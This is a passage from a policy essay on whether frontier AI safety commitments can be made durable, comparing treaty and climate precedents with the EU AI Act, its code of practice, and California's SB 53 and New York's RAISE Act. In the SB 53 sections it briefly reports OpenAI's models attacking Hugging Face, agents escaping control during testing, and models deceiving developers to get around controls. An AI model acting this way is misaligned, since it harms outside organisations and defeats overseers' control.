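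However, HFCs were an easy case. American chemical companies had developed replacements and stood to profit from selling them, and the amendment restricts trade in HFCs with countries that stay outside it. Industry groups lobbied for the statute. The statute would probably have been harder to pass, and easier to repeal, if it had required companies to give up their best product without a replacement.

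Members of the Montreal Protocol can allow limited exceptions for important uses of banned chemicals. An environmental group argued that the EPA had allowed more of the pesticide methyl bromide than the members' decisions permitted. In 2006 an appeals court refused to enforce those decisions because they were international political commitments that Congress had not made law. Under the MIRI draft, a developer might likewise be able to legally keep following an old training limit unless the implementing statute required an American agency to adopt each new one.

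### The Paris Agreement

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, each time on a president's decision alone. Barack Obama brought the country in in 2016 without a Senate vote, and Congress never passed a law requiring it to meet his emissions target. Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2019, and the country left in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country left a year later.

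Several state climate laws stayed in force throughout the US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. California law requires the state to cut emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. In July 2017, weeks after Trump first announced that the US would leave, California's legislators extended the state's carbon market by a two-thirds majority. In 2025 they extended it again, until 2045. New York passed a climate law in 2019, while the first withdrawal was under way.

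California was mostly following its own policy rather than the Paris Agreement. It passed its first major climate law in 2006, nine years before governments adopted the agreement. State laws also can't bind the rest of the country, so California keeping its target doesn't require a company in Texas to cut its emissions.

New York's law shows that a statute can remain in force while a government fails to carry it out. Regulators had until the start of 2024 to issue rules for reaching the targets but missed the deadline. Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a judge ordered the state to issue the rules. Governor Kathy Hochul instead asked legislators for more time. The groups could sue under the state law, which they could not have done under the Paris Agreement, but the state could still try to change the law after losing.

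A federal law can also override a state one. California needs federal permission to set its own pollution standards for cars, and it had obtained permission for a rule phasing out sales of new petrol cars by 2035. About a dozen other states had adopted the rule. In June 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled the permission, and California sued. That single federal measure disrupted a policy in many states, and state AI laws now face the same danger.

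### From the EU's AI Act to a company's framework

The EU has the longest chain of implementing measures for frontier AI, headed by the AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2024. The European Parliament has also endorsed joining the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

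Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The code of practice fills in some of the detail. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Each signatory must write a safety framework, set the levels of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why.

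Anthropic has signed the code, so a version of its old pause commitment still applies in Europe. The commitment is less strict than it sounds, because the company decides which risks are acceptable and can change that decision. But it now has to justify the decision to officials who can demand documents and test the model. If they find a serious risk, they can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

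OpenAI's frameworks are some evidence that this chain can restore something a company has dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework. The EU code, published three months later, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, describes as aligning OpenAI's practices with California's law and the EU code. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the same four risks as in the code.

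A company with two frameworks, like OpenAI or Anthropic, can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one and give regulators a vaguer, less risky one. The law then makes only the vaguer document harder to drop, and the company can still rewrite the voluntary one at any time.

### How companies negotiated, signed and refused the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They took comments on three drafts from AI companies, academics, campaigners and governments, then published the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks late. A vice president of the Commission called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The code therefore counts as a negotiated agreement, though the companies didn't bargain with one organised opponent, unlike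 the clothing brands that negotiated with unions in Bangladesh.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. The list on the European Commission's website later had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI as a partial signatory. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules and other parts it considered harmful to innovation.

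Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). No major Chinese developer has signed it either.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw from the code of practice at any time. It would still have to comply with the Act, as would a company that never signed, and could show that it does by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It might also face more requests for information and access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect smaller fines.

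A company that leaves the code therefore still has the same duties under the Act, but it has more paperwork and gets more attention from the AI Office. The company and the AI Office may disagree, however, about what the Act's broad duties require. Meta could argue that some measure in the code goes beyond the law, and it might win, in which case it would not have to follow that measure.

The code is also hard to make stricter. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, but it will invite signatories to sign each new version. A company could therefore refuse an updated code it found too demanding. Under the shipping treaty SOLAS, by contrast, a government that does nothing is bound by a new technical rule.

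### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out the code.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days of sales, or €1.5 billion for a provider with a turnover of €50 billion. If a company thought it had a 50% chance of being fined 3%, the fine would deter only breaches worth less to it than about five and a half days of sales.

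Only the Commission can impose these fines. A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model, but members of the public have no similar right under this part of the Act. A fined company can appeal to the EU's courts.

At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months. It took two years to investigate and fine X under the Digital Services Act, so a first fine for an AI developer before 2027 would be surprising. Until the Commission issues one, it will be hard to tell whether companies follow the code because they fear the AI Act or because the code is convenient.

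### What SB 53 makes permanent

California's SB 53 also ties the law directly to a company's own framework, with no official code in between. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

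The law doesn't require any particular threshold or safeguard, or a promise to pause. A developer that has made such a promise can drop it, as long as it publishes any material modification and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out.

The developer in the earlier example has promised to wait for safeguards but wants to release its model. If it releases the model on 15 June and removes the promise on 1 July, it has probably broken SB 53, because it failed to follow its framework. If it instead removes the promise on 1 July and then releases the model on 15 July, it has probably complied. Its justification isn't due until 31 July, more than two weeks after the release.

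In a middle case, the developer could change its framework internally on 14 June, release the model the next day, and publish the change on 14 July. It would argue that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change. California's attorney general could reply that the developer had to follow the framework on its website, and that any claim to be following it in the meantime was false. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A court would have to decide which reading was right.

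Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to publish any weaker framework 30 days before it takes effect. Employees, customers and officials would then have a month to object.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about 18 hours' worth, for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level above which the law counts a developer as large. Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, would take in $1 million in less than two hours. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $138 million for the same company. A court could find several violations in one episode, but it would need to find a great many for the penalties to be a significant expense for a leading developer.

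SB 53's whistleblower protections may do more to hold companies to their commitments. A developer may not punish employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a breach to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Judges can also order temporary protection while the case continues. These rights don't depend on the company's framework, so the company can't remove them by amending it.

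### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first public allegation in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cyber risk. The group said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

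This was a fairly small dispute, but it exposed a weakness in the law. A developer writes its own rule and, if the rule is unclear, can explain its meaning on the day it releases the model. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of "Critical" cyber ability. If it did, OpenAI would have needed stronger safeguards before continuing development.

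In September, the Midas Project further alleged that OpenAI had published no ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under its Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for a rating from one to three in each of four risk categories. OpenAI denied breaking the law and, Capital reports, said it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it considers the basis of its approach. The group answered that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. If the group is right, the EU code led OpenAI to include manipulation and loss of control in a company document but not in its published results.

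These allegations come from advocates, and OpenAI disputes the published ones about its releases, so they don't prove that it broke the law. But they do show that outsiders can use SB 53 to ask precise questions. Before the law, a company accused of ignoring its framework could answer that the framework was voluntary.

### Why California turned to older laws

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisances. These laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a civil penalty, apart from its protections for whistleblowers. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered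 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest match is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Many of these cases may have fallen below the law's threshold.

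OpenAI told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through other organisations' security, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Engadget calls this a reversal, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more careful, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor asked for consistent rules and didn't mention SB 53.

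A company that has just spent heavily on monitoring has good reason to want its rivals to do the same. This is some evidence that a law can create supporters among the companies it regulates. But OpenAI was facing investigations at the time, so it had a reason to look cooperative.

In November four private groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. California's 2004 limit on private suits could end the case early. If it doesn't, the groups might be able to treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice and ask for an injunction. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but the law doesn't mention injunctions.

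### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed it with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

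Companies had their best opportunity to weaken New York's law before it was enacted. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the one Governor Hochul signed that December. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing, Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

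Illinois's SB 315 is a third similar measure. In June 2026 OpenAI cited it, along with the California and New York laws, as evidence of a consensus on the core of frontier AI governance. A company that wanted to stop publishing a framework might have to persuade three legislatures to change their laws, but it could still rewrite most of the framework's contents without their approval.

| Law | What the developer can change alone | What only lawmakers can remove | Maximum penalty |
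|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Its framework, the risks it accepts, and whether it signs the code | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The framework's contents, if it publishes a justification for material changes | Duties to publish a framework, follow it and describe compliance truthfully | $1 million per violation |
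| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Most of the framework's contents | Duties similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The EU delayed part of its AI Act before companies had to obey it. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were mostly due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review. Most of the rules will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will start in August 2028.

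The European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to approve the change, which took about eight months. That gave companies plenty of warning and opponents time to argue. Parliament and the governments also used the change to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

But the extra approvals didn't stop the delay, and the delay may weaken other deadlines. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from it, and those that counted on a postponement were right, so more companies may wait next time. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force and stayed in force, which suggests that a duty is less likely to be delayed or dropped once companies have started to comply with it. But those duties may have stayed in force simply because they were cheaper to meet or because fewer companies objected to them.

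### Federal efforts to override state laws

A federal statute can override state AI laws (*pre-emption*), a threat the EU's AI Act doesn't face. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties, who were also defending their own powers, objected in a letter announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and the final bill left the ban out.

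In December 2025, Trump then signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal money. The order didn't repeal any state law, and Hochul signed New York's Act about a week later. So far the state laws have held up better than the Paris Agreement did, because a president can't remove them without Congress or a court.

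SB 53 gives way where federal law pre-empts it, as any state law would even without a clause stating this. More unusually, it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company might therefore be able to exempt it by contract, without asking Congress.

OpenAI has proposed a gentler form of pre-emption, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute and then stop states from regulating the same risks. The federal government would also test the most capable models before release. This could make the duties more durable, since a developer couldn't escape them by winning over one state, and repeal would need an act of Congress. But the duties would then depend on a single law, which one Congress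 could weaken for the whole country.

Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the federal tests and auditors would take years to create. If pre-emption took effect in January 2027 and the federal system wasn't ready until January 2029, developers would go two years without a working state or federal system. Even after that, OpenAI's plan wouldn't let government testers block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government stop or reverse a release that failed its tests.

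Congress could avoid a gap in enforcement by keeping each state duty in force until a federal agency was ready to enforce an equivalent one. It could also set a national minimum and let states go further. Developers would dislike following several sets of rules, but they already do in Europe and the United States, and the published frameworks suggest that one document can satisfy more than one government.
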